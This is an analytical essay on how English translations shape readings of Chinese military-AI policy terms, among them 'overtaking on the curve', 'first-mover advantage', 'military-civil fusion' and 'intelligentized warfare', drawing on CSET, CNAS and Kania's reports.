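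*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024), a CSET study of Chinese defence experts, quotes the remark once and translates the headline twice. *Overtaking on the Curve?* (Lee 2023), written for a research group at a German military university, has what appears to be another version of the same remark, though it attributes it only to the commission's director and the footnote cites a 2020 press conference.

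| Source | English version | Who is to be overtaken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bresnick, main text | "overtake [competitors] on the curve" | competitors, in brackets |
| Bresnick, note 7 | "Turn Sharply to Surpass" | nobody named |
| Bresnick, note 15 | "Overtake Other Countries" | other countries, without brackets |
| Lee | "overtaking (more advanced militaries) on the curve" | more advanced militaries, in parentheses |

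The Chinese phrase doesn't need to name a rival because the verb already has an object. Chaoche combines chao, "pass", and che, "car". "Overtake" in English usually needs an object, which is probably why both writers added a word. Bresnick marks the addition with brackets and Lee with parentheses. In "Overtake Other Countries" the addition is unmarked and the bend is missing, so a reader would not guess that the original was a cliché about driving.

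The additions are still reasonable, since overtaking implies that somebody is in front. Lee's "more advanced militaries" is the best because it keeps the admission that the PLA is behind, which "competitors" loses. In 2017 the most advanced military was the American one. Kania reports that the PLA sees the US military as a "powerful adversary" (强敌) and measures itself against it. Lee adds that American intervention is the main obstacle to a successful Chinese attack on Taiwan. The claim that Liu hoped AI would help the PLA pass the United States is therefore probably right, but the evidence for it comes from this context rather than the idiom.

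Kania's own translation of the idiom is harder to defend. In the article for The Strategy Bridge, the PLA seeks to overtake the US military by "cutting corners". A note explains the literal image of passing someone around a bend, but in English, cutting corners means doing careless work to save time or money, which Liu was not recommending. This is a mistranslation in the strict sense, and it makes the PLA sound sloppy rather than more threatening.

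*How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, an article published by the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, says that Chinese military theorists see a rare opportunity for "leapfrog development" over adversaries. The words "over adversaries" are outside the quotation marks, so the American writers have added a rival here too, though it is easier to miss. The article later attributes the theorists' hope to China as a whole, saying that the country "believes it is racing toward AI-enabled future military dominance", although it describes the theorists' writings as "not authoritative".

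Some Chinese experts doubt that the PLA can overtake anyone soon. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focused on 59 that discussed obstacles. The experts worried about poor data and sensors, weak testing, and AI systems that commanders could not trust. Many of the articles cast doubt on China's ability to develop technologies it would need to match or surpass the US military. Most of these experts are hopeful about AI in general, but they dispute the optimism behind the metaphor, though not the metaphor itself. Bresnick warns that censorship may have removed other critical views, so the published doubts could be milder than the private ones.

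The official record also contains doubts. According to Lee, China's 2019 defence white paper described a large gap between the PLA and the leading militaries and a risk that the gap would widen. In *The Development and Challenges of China's Military Intelligentization*, the Taiwanese researchers Chai and Hsieh (2024) see a "window of opportunity" for China to narrow the gap with the United States, but they don't expect China to reverse its disadvantage in military AI in the short term.

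### From a head start to an ever-widening lead

The most ambitious reading of any of the four phrases is in CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022). They note that the 2017 plan has a goal of "first mover advantage" (先发优势). In AI's case, they write, this "implies an ever-widening gap" between China, as the front-runner, and less capable nations, because of AI's "(projected) ability to generate better versions of itself".

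With the missing steps filled in, the argument runs as follows:

1. The State Council wants China to have a first-mover advantage in AI.
2. If it succeeds, China will be ahead of every other country.
3. AI will become able to build better versions of itself.
4. The country with the best AI will therefore improve its AI the fastest.
5. Other countries will not be able to invent, copy or buy the improvements quickly enough to keep up.
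6. China's lead will keep growing.

The phrase supports only the first step, and the second follows if the advantage is large enough. Hannas and colleagues themselves add the idea of self-improving AI, which they openly present as a projection. They don't discuss whether other countries could copy the leader, although their conclusion depends on the answer. In ordinary business use, a first mover may gain customers, patents or influence over standards, and may still lose them to a rival who learns from its mistakes. The Chinese term has the same limits, which is why Chinese economists have a separate word for the latecomer's advantage.

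It is also unclear whether Hannas and colleagues use "implies" to forecast what would happen if China got ahead or to describe what the drafters wanted. The forecast does not depend on the translation of xianfa youshi. It applies equally to the United States, whose lead would also keep growing if the steps about self-improvement and copying are correct. The claim about intentions needs evidence that the drafters had self-improving AI in mind in 2017, and their use of a common economic term does not provide any.

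The rest of the plan offers little support for linking "first-mover advantage" to self-improving AI. The phrase first appears in the opening paragraph, where China's State Council wants to build China's first-mover advantage in the development of AI (构筑我国人工智能发展的先发优势). It appears again among the basic principles, where, in DigiChina's translation, it follows a call for more "original innovation capability" and leads to "high-end leading development". This sounds like a wish to invent things instead of copying them. The plan's closest goal to self-improvement is "AI with autonomous learning ability", which China should have by 2025. A program that learns from its own experience has this ability, even if it could never design its successor.

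Another of the basic principles encourages "open-source sharing" and Chinese participation in global AI research. This suggests that the government did not expect the first country with self-improving AI to leave everyone else behind, since that expectation would give it a strong reason to keep its best work secret. It is only mild evidence, because China was behind in 2017 and a follower has more to gain than to lose from sharing.

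The study also gives reasons for caution. Hannas and colleagues write that nobody knows whether the arrival of advanced AI will be "smooth or discontinuous", and they call it unproductive to ask who will reach AGI first. That question would be extremely important if the front-runner's lead kept widening.

Later Chinese commentary does describe large rewards for being first. The article on Laoyaoba calls AI a strategic high ground in competition between great powers, and says whoever seizes the early opportunity will have more say in international affairs. Translators should not soften this competitive aim, but having more say than others is very different from having a lead that grows forever.

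"First-mover advantage" is an accurate translation. Replacing it with "head start" or "early lead" would leave the same gap in the argument, which would also exist in Chinese.

### When a cliché states a real aim

People can mean the clichés they use. In the car industry, the phrase "changing lanes" came with a national programme, public money and, eventually, millions of cars, so a foreign carmaker that dismissed it as empty talk would have made an expensive mistake.

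The PLA term shashoujian (杀手锏) is a similar case. English writers translate it as "trump card" or "assassin's mace", and it comes from a folktale in which a trick weapon disables a stronger enemy. According to The Strategy Bridge, the Central Military Commission reportedly decided to speed up work on shashoujian weapons after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Jiang Zemin, who then led the commission, is said to have told it to develop whatever "the enemy is most fearful of". The secret weapons programme that followed reportedly produced the DF-21D, a missile for attacking aircraft carriers. Foreign analysts could have learned very little from the folktale alone, but the programme and the missile showed them what the term meant in practice and that it concerned the US Navy.

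Liu's remark deserves more weight than an anonymous editorial because his commission was responsible for promoting military innovation. Budgets for AI weapons designed for use against American forces, or exercises that tested those weapons against American tactics, would be better evidence that the PLA was trying to overtake the United States. For the leap in the 2017 plan, the best evidence would be funding for the research fields the drafters listed and targets that measured China against a named country.

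The CSET inference needs different evidence, such as planning papers in which officials discuss AI that designs its own successors, or large amounts of computing power reserved for that work. Such papers would support the claim even without the phrase "first-mover advantage".

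## Military-civil fusion or civil-military integration

Junmin ronghe (军民融合) is China's policy of joining its military and civilian economies. It has a Party commission, dozens of investment funds, and laboratories that technology companies share with arms makers. Americans call it "military-civil fusion", and senior US officials have said that it requires every company in China to share its technology with the army.

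Unlike in the other cases, the more alarming translation, "military-civil fusion", is also the more accurate. Beijing's own translators often wrote "civil-military integration", which they also used for an older, different policy.

### Three Chinese terms, one English name

Jun (军) means "military". Min (民) means "civilian" or "the people", and here it can refer to almost anything non-military, including private industry. Successive leaders have put different verbs after the pair. *Military-Civil Fusion Terminology* (Stone, 2021), a reference guide for CASI, traces the history of each version and gives its usual English translation.

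| Chinese | Literal sense of the verb | Period of use | English versions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 军民结合 (junmin jiehe) | join, combine | Since the 1950s, with a peak in the 1980s | "civil-military integration", "military-civil integration" |
| 军民融合 (junmin ronghe) | melt together, merge | Since the 2000s, with a peak in the 2010s | "military-civil fusion", but often "civil-military integration" in official English |
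| 军民一体化 (junmin yitihua) | make into one body | Since the 1990s, with a peak in the 2010s | "unification" of military and civil efforts, or "civil-military integration" for American practice |

Chinese specialists compare jiehe to parts coming together in a machine, and ronghe to a chemical or nuclear reaction. Stone quotes Xiang Qiao, a senior manager at China's state aircraft engine company, who said that the forces in jiehe add up, whereas the force from ronghe can be "infinitely great". His claim is promotional, but it shows that people in the arms industry saw a difference between the two terms.

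The policies also differed in practice. Under Deng Xiaoping, jiehe mostly moved resources out of the armed forces. In 1978 he told the defence industries to devote at least half their capacity to civilian goods, and in the 1980s they built 475 production lines to make them. The makers of Changhong televisions and Jialing motorcycles began as defence companies. Some military research academies lost two-thirds of their research funding for 1985.

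The Wire China dates the leadership's use of ronghe to 2007, when Hu Jintao called for a path of fusion "with Chinese characteristics". Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015. By then it extended beyond factories to education, logistics, emergency management, space, cyberspace and AI. Deng wanted arms factories to make televisions, whereas Xi wants companies that make drones and software for civilians to supply the army too. This shift began slightly before the leadership adopted ronghe, since a slogan about civilian firms joining defence work, min can jun (民参军), dates from 2005.

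English readers could easily miss the switch from jiehe to ronghe. Kania pointed out in *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States* (The Strategy Bridge) that official translations often used "civil-military integration" for both terms, and gave a Xinhua report from January 2017 as an example. The official English translation of Hu's report to the 2012 Party congress reads "a Chinese-style path that integrates the development of military and civilian sectors", which is evidently the slogan that Stone and The Wire China translate with "fusion". Anyone who followed Chinese policy through such texts would have seen one policy continuing for thirty years. Kania wrote that the switch to ronghe "could be dismissed as semantic, but it is also profound", and that Chinese scholars now accept "fusion" as accurate.

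On its own, "integration" is a good translation of ronghe. Ronghe is common in Chinese policy writing, and it appears in many passages of the 2017 plan that are unrelated to the military. DigiChina translated it there as the "integration" of AI with the economy and the "convergence" of academic disciplines, where "fusion" would be awkward. But "integration" was already used to translate another Chinese term. When Chinese writers contrast the two terms, a translator needs two English words, and "fusion" keeps the contrast.

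"Integration" hides how much Beijing wanted, but "fusion" has drawbacks too. It reminds English readers of hydrogen bombs, whereas physicists in mainland China call nuclear fusion jubian (聚变), not ronghe, though some Chinese specialists do compare ronghe to a nuclear reaction. "Fusion" also sounds like something that has already happened, so it can exaggerate how much Beijing had achieved. *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (CNAS, 2021), which Kania co-wrote, describes the fusion as "primarily aspirational" and quotes an official commentary in which the country was only just moving from "initial fusion to deep fusion".

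### The 2017 plan in two vocabularies

In its 2017 plan, China's State Council used "ronghe" every time it discussed military and civilian cooperation. DigiChina's translation has three different English versions of the term, none of which includes "fusion".

| Part of the plan | Chinese | DigiChina's English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic principles | 军民深度融合发展新格局 | "new pattern of civil-military integration" |
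| Innovation platforms | 军民深度融合的要求 | "requirements of deep military-civil integration" |
| Section on AI and defence | 人工智能领域军民融合 | "military-civilian integration in the AI domain" |

The first version also leaves out shendu (深度), "deep", the word that official commentary used for the more advanced stage of the policy.

In the commentary that Creemers and colleagues published with the translation, Kania used the other term, writing of "a national strategy for military-civil fusion (军民融合)". Four days earlier, Kania (2017) had also put "Military-Civil Fusion" in the subtitle of *The Dual-Use Dilemma in China's New AI Plan*. A reader of both DigiChina documents on 1 August could have thought that the commentary discussed a policy missing from the plan.

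Nothing suggests that anyone meant to soften the text. The four translators worked fast and probably divided the plan among them. They translated another phrase with the same verb, 跨界融合, as "cross-domain integration" near the beginning and "cross-sectoral convergence" later.

Other translators added to the confusion. Tianjin drew up a local programme to carry out the 2017 plan and other documents. CSET's translation, *Tianjin Municipal Action Plan for Military-Civil Fusion Special Projects in Intelligent Technology*, uses "fusion" in its title and opening. Someone tracing the policy from Beijing to Tianjin in English would see "integration" replaced by the stronger-sounding "fusion", although the Chinese term is the same in both cities.

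DigiChina's translation of the section on AI and defence has errors that matter more than the choice between "fusion" and "integration". The State Council tells planners to organise research on basic AI theory and key technologies 以军民共享共用为导向, "with military and civilian sharing and joint use as the guide". DigiChina's version mentions only "research and development in the common theory and critical common technology", which omits the military purpose. The State Council also calls for AI to support junshi tuiyan (军事推演), which means wargaming or simulation. DigiChina translates this as "military deduction", and Kania repeated the phrase in her commentary. The State Council also wants to encourage strong civilian research teams to take on defence projects, but DigiChina's translation, "Encourage and advantage people's scientific research forces", is barely intelligible.

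A corrected translation supports a stronger claim than DigiChina's translation did. In 2017 the State Council wanted to plan basic AI research so that the army could use the results, and it wanted "all kinds of AI technology" to enter defence innovation quickly. It also wanted defence research to reach civilian industry, a goal that critics of the policy seldom quote. For civilian researchers, however, it used the verb "encourage" (鼓励). It was firmer only about the shared innovation platforms, which it said should open to military use under existing rules. These passages do not require private AI companies to work for the army.

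### The commission, the funds and the American models

China created the Central Commission for the Development of Military-Civil Fusion in January 2017. Kania suggested that Beijing may have done so partly because earlier efforts had lacked strong leadership. In August 2017 the government issued a plan for science and technology projects under the policy that prioritized biology, AI and quantum technology. Cities and provinces set up industrial parks and "demonstration zones".

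Investors and officials also started more than 35 funds from 2015 on, with an expected total of 447 billion yuan ($68.5 billion) over several years. CNAS warned against taking this figure at face value. Some funds did not spend all they had raised, some may have claimed more than they raised, and some of the money may have gone back to the state arms makers whose monopoly the policy was supposed to break.

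The internet company Baidu and the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group run the best-known joint laboratory, where they work on applying AI, big data and cloud computing to military command. Tsinghua University studies how people and machines can operate together, with support from the Central Military Commission. Tianjin has an AI centre for military-civil fusion in partnership with the army's Academy of Military Science. A 2019 trade fair in Beijing, meant to show commercial technology to military buyers, included an armoured vehicle that could launch a dozen drones for reconnaissance or suicide attacks.

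Much of this imitates the United States. Chinese specialists still cite *Assessing the Potential for Civil-Military Integration*, a 1994 report from the Office of Technology Assessment, then a research agency of Congress. Some describe the science commission that General Liu directed as an answer to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In Shenzhen, the commission set up a small "rapid response" group that some Chinese reports called "China's DIUx", after the Pentagon's office in Silicon Valley. The group's first projects included intelligent target recognition.

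Chinese scholars often use junmin ronghe for American practice too, and many think the United States has the highest level of fusion in the world. Others prefer yitihua, the third term in Stone's list. Beijing's official English translation therefore gave the Chinese policy the same name as its American model, whether or not the translators intended to. The name was at least partly accurate, because the policy does resemble American practice.

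The Strategy Bridge article also describes how the Chinese and American systems differ. American links between companies and the military grew over decades, mostly without a central plan, while Beijing is trying to create something similar much faster by government order. The Chinese policy is also broader than the partnerships that the Pentagon promotes. Large e-commerce companies have provided China's air force with delivery drones, and shipping companies have joined drills in carrying troops across the sea, which would be useful in an invasion of Taiwan. American companies can also refuse military work more safely than Chinese ones.

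### How many companies take part

The fourth "myth" in the CNAS report is that "Nearly every Chinese enterprise is already actively involved" in fusion, so any research with a Chinese partner is likely to help the Chinese military. The wording is CNAS's own summary of a sweeping suspicion of Chinese companies, which the report acknowledges did not appear to be a mainstream view. The closest statement it quotes is from General Joseph Dunford, then the highest-ranking US military officer, who warned that Google's work in China could bring "direct benefit to the Chinese military". His warning was about where technology might end up, and it could be true without every Chinese company being a military supplier.

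CNAS answered the myth mainly with numbers, citing Chinese experts' estimate that 2 percent of the country's private high-tech companies did defence work in 2019, mostly in supporting roles. In 2016 only about 1,000 private companies had the certificate required to develop or produce advanced weapons systems. Companies with foreign investors, including investors from Hong Kong and Macau, could not get the certificate unless officials made an exception, which ruled out many of the big technology companies. The security company Qihoo 360 moved its stock listing from the United States to China, apparently to prove its loyalty.

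These figures are enough to refute the claim about "nearly every" company. They don't settle the question for AI, where a handful of companies do much of the important work. The 2 percent counts a small maker of sensors and a giant like Huawei as one company each. CNAS itself lists military connections for several of the giants:

- Baidu had its laboratory for command systems, and helped to organise a military contest in machine reading together with iFlytek, a speech recognition company.
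- Alibaba's cloud business apparently supported data centres for fusion projects.
- Huawei had worked on 5G with an army university.

By 2021, several of China's best-known AI companies had some link to the army, though the public record rarely shows how large the link was. The comparable estimate for 2010 was less than 1 percent, so participation had at least doubled by 2019. CNAS calls this "marginal progress", which is fair given that this was a national priority, but the upward trend makes the 2019 figure a poor guide to 2026.

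Chinese universities are more deeply involved in military-civil fusion than companies are. CNAS counts several hundred that receive military funding, teach military students or do defence research. An American laboratory choosing a Chinese partner therefore has more reason to worry about a university than about a randomly chosen start-up, although the usual warnings are about tech companies.

### "Fusion" in American policy

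In the second half of Donald Trump's first term, the phrase "military-civil fusion" moved from specialist reports into speeches. Vice President Mike Pence said that companies in China, including foreign ones, had to share their technology with the military "by law and presidential fiat". Secretary of State Mike Pompeo told an audience in Silicon Valley in January 2020 that Chinese companies and researchers had to do so "under penalty of law". Officials and members of Congress cited fusion to argue for more investigations into intellectual property theft, for keeping Huawei out of American networks, and for separating American and Chinese supply chains.

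CNAS found no such law. China's legislature had been considering one since 2012, and a draft existed by late 2018, but it made little progress. Chinese experts complained that the lack of a law was holding the policy back. Other statutes impose broad duties, but none sets up a system of compulsory technology transfer. The National Security Law of 2015, for example, obliges all citizens and companies to "safeguard national security", which a determined official could stretch to cover a request for software.

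Pence and Pompeo were more accurate about the Party's power over companies than about Chinese law. According to CNAS, if the Party badly wants a company's technology, it does not need a statute to force the company to hand it over. But companies do resist ordinary requests. When regulators asked the taxi company Didi for user data, Didi printed the data on paper to make it harder to use. Tencent and Alibaba at first refused to give the central bank data for its credit scoring programme. Coercion also works poorly for building weapons that need thousands of willing suppliers, and most of the policy consists of incentives.

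The investor Peter Thiel went further and said that an amendment to China's constitution required all research in the country to be shared with the army. Translation probably did cause this error, through the word "constitution" rather than "fusion". English uses "constitution" for both xianfa (宪法), the supreme law of the state, and the Party's zhangcheng (章程), which is closer to "charter". In October 2017 the Party added fusion to a list of seven strategies in its charter, along with reviving the countryside and sustainable development. The charter binds only Party members, and the sentence listing the strategies contains no instruction to share research.

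In May 2020 a presidential proclamation gave the phrase legal force in the United States by restricting visas for Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions involved in the "military-civil fusion strategy". It defined the strategy as "actions … to acquire and divert foreign technologies". CNAS objected that this definition describes technology transfer in general and misses most of the Chinese policy. For example, a university that trains military officers with Chinese funding takes part in fusion as Beijing understands it, even if it acquires no foreign technology, while someone who steals a chip design for a commercial rival may have no connection with fusion.

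In November 2020 the Trump administration named 31 companies as contributors to military-civil fusion and banned Americans from buying their shares. One of them was Hikvision, which sells surveillance cameras to police and military customers.

A different English word would have changed little in any of these cases. If Pence had said "civil-military integration", his claim would still have depended on a law that did not exist. The proclamation had its own definition, so the same students would have lost their visas under any label. Whether the share ban is justified depends on what each company sold to the army. Dunford's warning doesn't depend on the word either and remains plausible for companies like Baidu.

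The word "fusion" probably affected how much attention the policy received. "Civil-military integration" was an American term for something Washington wanted at home, so it would have been an awkward name for a foreign threat. Liza Tobin, director for China on the National Security Council from 2019 to 2021, told The Wire China that the administration made "an explicit policy choice" to talk about fusion more and "made it radioactive."

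### The phrase disappears from the five-year plans

The Wire China counted at least ten mentions of military-civil fusion in the five-year plan of 2016 and none in the plan of 2021. Tobin credits American pressure for the change. She has an obvious interest in that explanation, but the timing and the behaviour of Chinese companies fit it. A national investment fund founded in 2018, with the finance ministry among its largest shareholders, has the characters for "military-civil fusion" in its name. At least 18 listed companies in which it invested deleted those characters from their shareholder reports or replaced them with asterisks. This left the name "National Industry Investment Fund", which does not exist in China's company records. The fund had invested in more than 150 companies and still held stakes in 99.

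The 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026 also avoids the phrase in the heading of its chapter on the subject. Chapter 56 is titled 巩固提高一体化国家战略体系和能力. EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* translates this as "Consolidation and Enhancement of the Integrated National Strategies and Strategic Capabilities". Sinocism's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, a bilingual version produced by the AI system Claude, has "Consolidating and Improving the Integrated National Strategic System and Capacity". The second is closer to the Chinese, but few readers would guess from either that the chapter is about the army and the economy.

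"Integrated" here translates yitihua, "made into one body", which if anything suggests a closer union than ronghe. Xi had already used the wording in October 2017, when fusion was at its height, telling the Party congress that China would "build integrated national strategies and strategic capabilities". Stone gives an almost identical phrase as the final goal of the fusion strategy, except that it begins with junmin, "military-civil", where the title of Chapter 56 has "national". Beijing has therefore dropped the policy's name but kept most of the name of its goal.

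The chapter calls for military and civilian authorities to coordinate their planning, share resources and make their technical standards compatible. Major infrastructure must meet defence requirements. The chapter also includes a commitment to improve "the channel for military adoption of frontier science and technology achievements" from civilian sources. It does not name AI, but "frontier science and technology" presumably includes it.

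EUCLERA's English version of the chapter doesn't use the word "fusion", but this is limited evidence about the Chinese wording, because "integration" can translate any of the three Chinese verbs. One sentence promotes "effective integration" between new productive forces and new combat capabilities, where the Chinese is probably ronghe, applied to different nouns. Another upholds "integration between military and civilian sides, and between peacetime and wartime". This looks very much like junmin jiehe, ping zhan jiehe (军民结合，平战结合), the opening words of a 1957 defence industry slogan. If so, the drafters returned to the oldest of the three terms after the second had become a liability, and the change is not visible in the English, as was the case in 2017.

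### Whether the policy faded or only its name

The view that the policy itself has faded has support beyond word counts. The law on fusion was stuck in drafting for years. The 2017 plan had a whole section on the military, while the AI Plus policy of August 2025 leaves it out. Results have also been disappointing. Tang's *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* cites a 2019 report in the army's own newspaper that the policy was moving slowly or had stalled in some regions. In March 2025 the same newspaper was still discussing how to simplify the certificates that civilian suppliers need.

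But the government is still writing new measures for the policy, which suggests that it has not lost interest. Tang calls Chapter 56 the "military–civil fusion" section and finds several items in it that are new to the five-year plans of the Xi era. One is a promise of "green channels" (绿色通道), fast routes for bringing advanced civilian technology into the army. EUCLERA's translation omits the word "green". Tang takes the promise as a sign of how many obstacles civilian companies still face on the ordinary route.

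Jamestown Foundation's *A Five Year Plan for Managed Confrontation* goes further and describes the new plan as the result of a ten-year project "to fuse national planning, security strategy, and technological control". "Fuse" is the writer's own verb, so it isn't evidence of the Chinese wording, and the description covers far more than the army's dealings with companies. But it supports the view that Beijing now treats military needs as one part of a larger effort to prepare the economy for conflict. That would give the drafters a reason other than American pressure to change the name.

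Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the policy of military-civil fusion continues, although the name has faded. AI Plus does not mention fusion, but this is weak evidence that the policy has ended, because Chapter 56, which came out seven months later, provides for every kind of advanced civilian technology. The fund reported by The Wire China also suggests that the policy continues, since companies that were merely losing interest in fusion would have had no reason to hide a shareholder.

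This conclusion is about intentions, and the results have been much less impressive. Ten years into Xi's strategy, when Beijing promised the green channels, planners were still trying to bring civilian companies into defence work. Tang thinks the latest measures could strengthen the PLA considerably if officials carry them out in full, and notes that new regulations and purges of senior officers have made it riskier to ignore such orders. If the channels work, the share of private high-tech companies doing defence work should rise well above the 2 percent estimated for 2019. An updated estimate, with a separate figure for AI companies, would be more useful to American policymakers than another count of the word "fusion".

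## "Intelligentized" warfare and the "battlefield singularity"

The PLA's word for the use of AI in war is zhinenghua (智能化). Most American analysts translate it as "intelligentization", a word few English speakers see outside writing about the Chinese army. The title of Kania's November 2017 report, *Battlefield Singularity*, refers to a point at which combat becomes too fast for the human mind to follow and commanders have to leave most decisions to machines.

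Zhinenghua ("intelligentization") is official policy, and Xi Jinping has endorsed it at two Party congresses. The "battlefield singularity" comes from one article by an author at an army college in Nanjing.

### The third stage

Zhineng (智能) means "intelligence" in the sense of mental ability, and hua (化) works like the English ending "-ise". Chinese defence writers divide the army's modernisation into three stages: mechanisation (机械化), informatisation (信息化) and zhinenghua. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), explains how each stage builds on the one before. Mechanisation gives the army enough modern weapons. Informatisation links the weapons and turns what they detect into data. This produces more data than people can handle, so in the third stage AI has to manage it, speed up decisions and run some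 of the weapons.

In practice, the PLA took up the third stage, zhinenghua, before it had finished the first, mechanisation. Xi told the 2017 Party congress that the army should speed up zhinenghua, but Bresnick points out that in the same speech Xi set 2020 as the date for achieving basic mechanisation.

Chinese authors also disagree about whether AI brings a new kind of war. Kania's *China's Quest for an AI Revolution in Warfare* (2017) reports that in 2015 Major General Wang Kebin, who had run the PLA's informatisation department, described digitalisation, networking and zhinenghua as three steps within a single "information revolution". A former senior industry ministry official titled his article on the subject "Intelligentization is the Core of Informatization".

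Two civilian scholars in Beijing, Jia and Wang (2020), went further in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义*, where they expected AI to produce "informatised war based on intelligent units" (基于智能单元的信息化战争). In their account, AI is a tool that processes data by explicit rules. It makes weapons more capable, unmanned weapons cheaper and decisions faster, but does not upset nuclear deterrence between great powers. If they are right, the third stage is an improved version of the second, and talk of a revolution is premature.

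### One word for factories, cities and armies

The word zhinenghua is not inherently military. In the 2017 plan, China's State Council applies it to industrial upgrading (产业智能化升级), city infrastructure (城市智能化基础设施) and social governance (社会治理智能化), and wants the courts to become more zhinenghua too. The plan also describes the whole economy moving from digitised to networked to zhinenghua, the same three steps that General Wang had listed for the information revolution two years earlier.

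Translators often render this family of words as "smart" or "intelligent" in civilian texts. CSET's translation of the AI Plus policy, for instance, uses "smart devices" and "intelligent economy". In texts about the military, translators often use "intelligentized" instead. The Pentagon uses that word in its annual reports on Chinese military power, as do most specialists who read PLA journals.

In a note to *Battlefield Singularity*, Kania wrote that the Chinese term "might also be translated as 'smart'", but that she preferred "intelligentization" because it showed the parallel with "informatization" and had been used in an article in China Military Science, a journal of the PLA's Academy of Military Science. The odd English word was therefore not an American invention to make the PLA sound sinister. In another note, she acknowledged that the Chinese term can describe either an autonomous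 drone or a "smart" device. Another coinage, "intelligecized warfare", appears in one of her endnotes for the work of Pang Hongliang, a National Defense University professor who published a book on the subject in the early 2000s.

CNA, an American defence research organisation, used the plainer word "intelligent", but its account of the concept was no milder. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021) describes a future battlefield "dominated by AI and autonomy". Beijing's own translators have also used plain words. They translated zhinenghua as "smart" when describing weapons in the 2015 defence white paper, and wrote in the 2019 white paper that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". The Chinese for the second phrase, 智能化战争初现端倪, is closer to "the first signs of intelligentized war have appeared". As in many of the texts that Mokry compared, the official English is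 a little less assertive than the original.

Commercial summaries also use "smart". China Policy's *military AI key to future wars* reports a Chinese scholar's view that AI will dominate the drive to make the military "smart".

All of these are defensible, and each has a cost:

- "Intelligentized" keeps the sense of a process and tells specialists that they are looking at a technical term, but it makes an ordinary Chinese word look exotic.
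- "Intelligent warfare" is good English, but it could mean war that somebody fights cleverly. "Military intelligence" is worse. Bresnick quotes researchers at Tsinghua University who think that "military intelligence in China is still in its infancy". They meant AI in the armed forces, but out of context the sentence seems to be about spies.
- "Smart" suits a weapon but sounds trivial for a war, and English speakers called guided bombs "smart" long before they contained any modern AI.

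"AI-enabled", which Bresnick uses in some of his headings, is probably the clearest translation for a general reader. Substituting it barely changes the main American claims. Kania's central point, that the PLA expects AI to become as important to future war as information technology is now, stays the same with any of these words.

Someone who reads about smart factories in one translation and intelligentized warfare in another will not realise that Chinese officials see both as parts of one change, and may take the military term for a unique doctrine with a hidden meaning. Conversely, if a translator writes "intelligentization" everywhere, a reader who knows the word from military reports could wrongly read a military meaning into a passage about sewers.

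### The article behind the singularity

On 18 March 2016, three days after the Go program AlphaGo finished beating the South Korean champion Lee Sedol, the PLA's news website China Military Online published an article by Chen Hanghui titled, in English, "Artificial Intelligence: Disruptively Changing the Rules of the Game". Kania identifies Chen as affiliated with the Nanjing Army Command College but gives no rank. The article was a signed commentary on where technology might lead, not an order, a regulation or a textbook.

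Scharre's *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from a 2023 book on AI and military power, gives the key sentence in English. Chen wrote that as AI and human-machine integration advance, combat will get faster until it reaches a "singularity" (奇点). The human brain will then be unable to keep up and "must give up most of the decision-making power to highly intelligent machines".

The sentence has few hedges. In this translation Chen writes "will" and "must" rather than "may", and his only condition is that the technology keeps improving. But he gives no date, and he has people giving up "most" of their power to decide rather than all of it. The second limit is clearer in Kania's summary of the rest of the article, where machines become the main fighters and people remain "planners, administrators, and commanders". In Kania's terms, people would be "on the loop", supervising with final authority, rather than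 "in the loop", approving each decision. A reader who knows only the word "singularity" would probably imagine something closer to science fiction.

The idea changed owners as it moved through English:

| Date | Text | Who expects or discusses the singularity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2016 | Chen's article | Chen |
| June 2017 | Kania, *China's Quest for an AI Revolution in Warfare* | "certain PLA thinkers" |
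| November 2017 | Kania, *Battlefield Singularity*, summary | "Certain PLA thinkers" |
| November 2017 | The same report, main text | "certain PLA thinkers", then "the PLA's speculation" |
| 2023 | Scharre | "Some Chinese military scholars", then Chen by name |

Chen's article is the only source for the singularity in both of Kania's texts. The report cites it four times, which makes the sourcing look broader than it is. The plural "thinkers" is partly fair, because other PLA authors did expect faster combat and more reliance on AI for decisions. AlphaGo's victory had prompted workshops on the subject, attended by people from the army's leading academies. But the report does not show that any of them shared Chen's idea of a singularity, and "the PLA's speculation" attributes one man's idea to an institution of about two million people.

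Kania did warn against reading the report that way. In one footnote, she says that her use of "the PLA" does not mean its leaders hold unified views, and that the PLA appeared to have no formal strategy for AI. Elsewhere she writes that there was no agreed set of ideas about AI in warfare, and that PLA officers were unlikely to agree on taking humans out of the loop. These caveats are right, but they appear in footnotes, while the word "singularity" is on the cover. The summary, which CASI reposted under the same title, does not contain those footnotes.

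Scharre, who had written the preface to Kania's report, handled the idea more carefully in his own book. He called it speculation and quoted Chen by name. He also noted that two Americans, the retired general John Allen and the entrepreneur Amir Husain, had described much the same development as "hyperwar", and he thought it unlikely in the near or even the medium term. Chen's 2016 forecast was thus first presented as the army's speculation, and by 2023 was partly credited to him again. Neither Kania nor Scharre called it doctrine, so readers who take it for doctrine have probably relied on the title.

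Kania's main question still applies if "the PLA's speculation" is replaced with "Chen's speculation". She asked whether the American emphasis on human judgement would still work in fighting at machine speed, and the answer depends on how fast machines fight, not on who predicted it. But her suggestion that the PLA might be more willing than the US military to remove people from decisions is a claim about an institution, so it needs evidence from more than one author.

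### What the Party and the army have endorsed

A Party congress report carries more weight than any other public text on the subject, because the general secretary delivers it every five years on behalf of the Central Committee and the PLA answers to the Party. The 2017 report called for faster military zhinenghua. In 2022 Xi told the next congress that the PLA should "accelerate the development of unmanned intelligent combat forces", as quoted in the English translation of Zhang Long's *The “Cans” and “Cannots” of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Xi also told the PLA to study the characteristics of "informatised and intelligentised war" (信息化智能化战争). These phrases commit the PLA to a direction but are too short to define it, and none mentions giving decisions to machines.

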